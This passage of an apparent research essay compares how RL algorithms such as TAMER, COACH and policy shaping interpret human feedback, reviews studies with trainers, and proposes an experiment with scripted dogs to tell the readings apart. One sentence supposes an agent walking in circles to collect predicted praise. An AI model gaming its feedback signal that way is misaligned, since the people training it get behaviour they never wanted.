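If algorithms embody different readings, people could train each algorithm to see which learns best. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, draws the familiar contrast between TAMER's fixed standard and COACH's changing one. A comparison using the same trainers, task and network would be informative, but the comparisons with people so far have not met all of those conditions.

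COACH has outperformed TAMER on a robot and in Minecraft, but the trainers were the researchers themselves. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), another survey, considers COACH potentially better than the original TAMER. It says that how COACH compares with other TAMER variants, including those that add an actor-critic or ordinary rewards, remains unclear.

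The studies with more trainers mostly compare methods that interpret feedback the same way. Zhang and colleagues compared their method, GUIDE, with a continuous version of Deep TAMER using 50 trainers. The two methods performed similarly in the bowling game, but in both maze games more trainers reached a given score with GUIDE. Both methods fit a fixed function to the feedback, so the result does not show whether feedback depends on the policy.

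*Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) used human trainers to compare policy shaping, which learns from criticism, with a method that takes spoken instructions about what to do. With a statistically equal amount of human input, the instruction method trained faster, finished episodes in fewer steps and earned more reward, and people found it less frustrating. The result favours instructions over criticism, but it does not show whether the criticism consisted of labels or advantages.

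No published experiment appears to compare TAMER, COACH and policy shaping using feedback from ordinary trainers. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review from the related field of preference learning, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the algorithms published between 2012 and 2024 on people other than the authors.

### Learning well with the wrong model

Even a fair comparison of algorithms would not show how people give feedback, because an algorithm can learn well from a wrong model of its trainer. In *Deep TAMER* (2017), nine people each trained an agent to play a bowling video game. The algorithm assumes a fixed feedback function, yet within 15 minutes every agent scored at least as well as its trainer had. A fixed function may be accurate enough over such a short period, or its errors may not have changed which action ranked highest.

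Cederborg and colleagues explicitly judge an interpretation of feedback by how well an agent learns from it. Because policy shaping succeeds, they conclude that its assumptions about people are reasonable. But their result on silence shows that an interpretation can be useful even when it contradicts the trainers' instructions.

An unsuitable reading of feedback can also work if the algorithm's settings limit its effects. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang (2020) had people teach Q-learners, which treat feedback as reward. People taught them fairly efficiently when the learners gave little weight to future reward and had a high learning rate. With these settings, a Q-learner mostly repeats what its trainer last approved of, so its success does not mean that people think in terms of long-run reward. Showing people how each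 response would change the learner's internal state helped them only slightly.

A model could predict every response correctly and still produce a bad agent, if the agent walked in circles to collect the predicted praise. Conversely, COACH would not need to model feedback as a label plus an advantage. At the garden gate, the label raises the feedback for the short path and lowers it for the other two, so the short path still comes out best.

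Georgiou and colleagues used each person's formula to generate scores for many more card choices, then trained a separate model on each set. Some sensible ways of scoring produced significantly better models than others, but the person's familiarity with machine learning or the game made no significant difference. A scoring rule can therefore be consistent and predictable but still a poor way to teach a machine.

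To find out which reading best explains what trainers do, researchers would have to fit each reading to part of each trainer's feedback and compare how well the readings predict the rest. This test is separate from measuring how well an agent learns.

### An experiment to tell the readings apart

The garden gate suggests a suitable design. Each trainer would teach several scripted dogs in random order. One dog habitually takes the flowerbed, one the long path and one the short path, and the trainer watches each for the same number of trips. Each dog then takes a test route, which might be any of the three. With route values of 0, 6 and 10, the predictions for the two paths are:

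| Dog's habit | Label: long, short | Advantage: long, short | Rising standard: long, short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowerbed | −, + | +6, +10 | +, + |
| Long path | −, + | 0, +4 | −, + |
| Short path | −, + | −4, 0 | −, + |

If trainers report advantages, the gap between the two paths' scores should be 4 points for every dog, and habitual actions should score zero. Comparing the scores removes any offset shared by all actions at the gate. If trainers' standards rise, the gap should be small or absent for the flowerbed dog and clear for the others. If trainers only label actions, the dog's habit should not affect the scores.

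Changing the length of the long path would be another check. If the path is still longer than the short one, its label stays the same but its advantage changes.

Before the test trip, the trainer should also say which route they expect the dog to take and what they think it will do afterwards. Their answers would help distinguish a trainer who misjudges the dog from one who ignores its habits. A separate button for encouragement would show how much of the praise for a flawless dog is politeness. Because every trainer sees several dogs, the experiment could also show whether each trainer blends labels with advantages or whether some trainers give labels and others give advantages.

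The slider's scale should leave room above the strongest response people normally give. Otherwise, both paths could earn the flowerbed dog the largest treat available, and the gap would disappear even for a trainer who is thinking in advantages.

Such an experiment would also have to be much larger than the original. If responses varied as much as they did in the dog study, it would need about 145 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7.5 points between the steady and degrading dogs. The original groups probably had around 20. The experiment would need fewer people if each person judged several dogs, provided that their response to one dog did not affect their response to the next.
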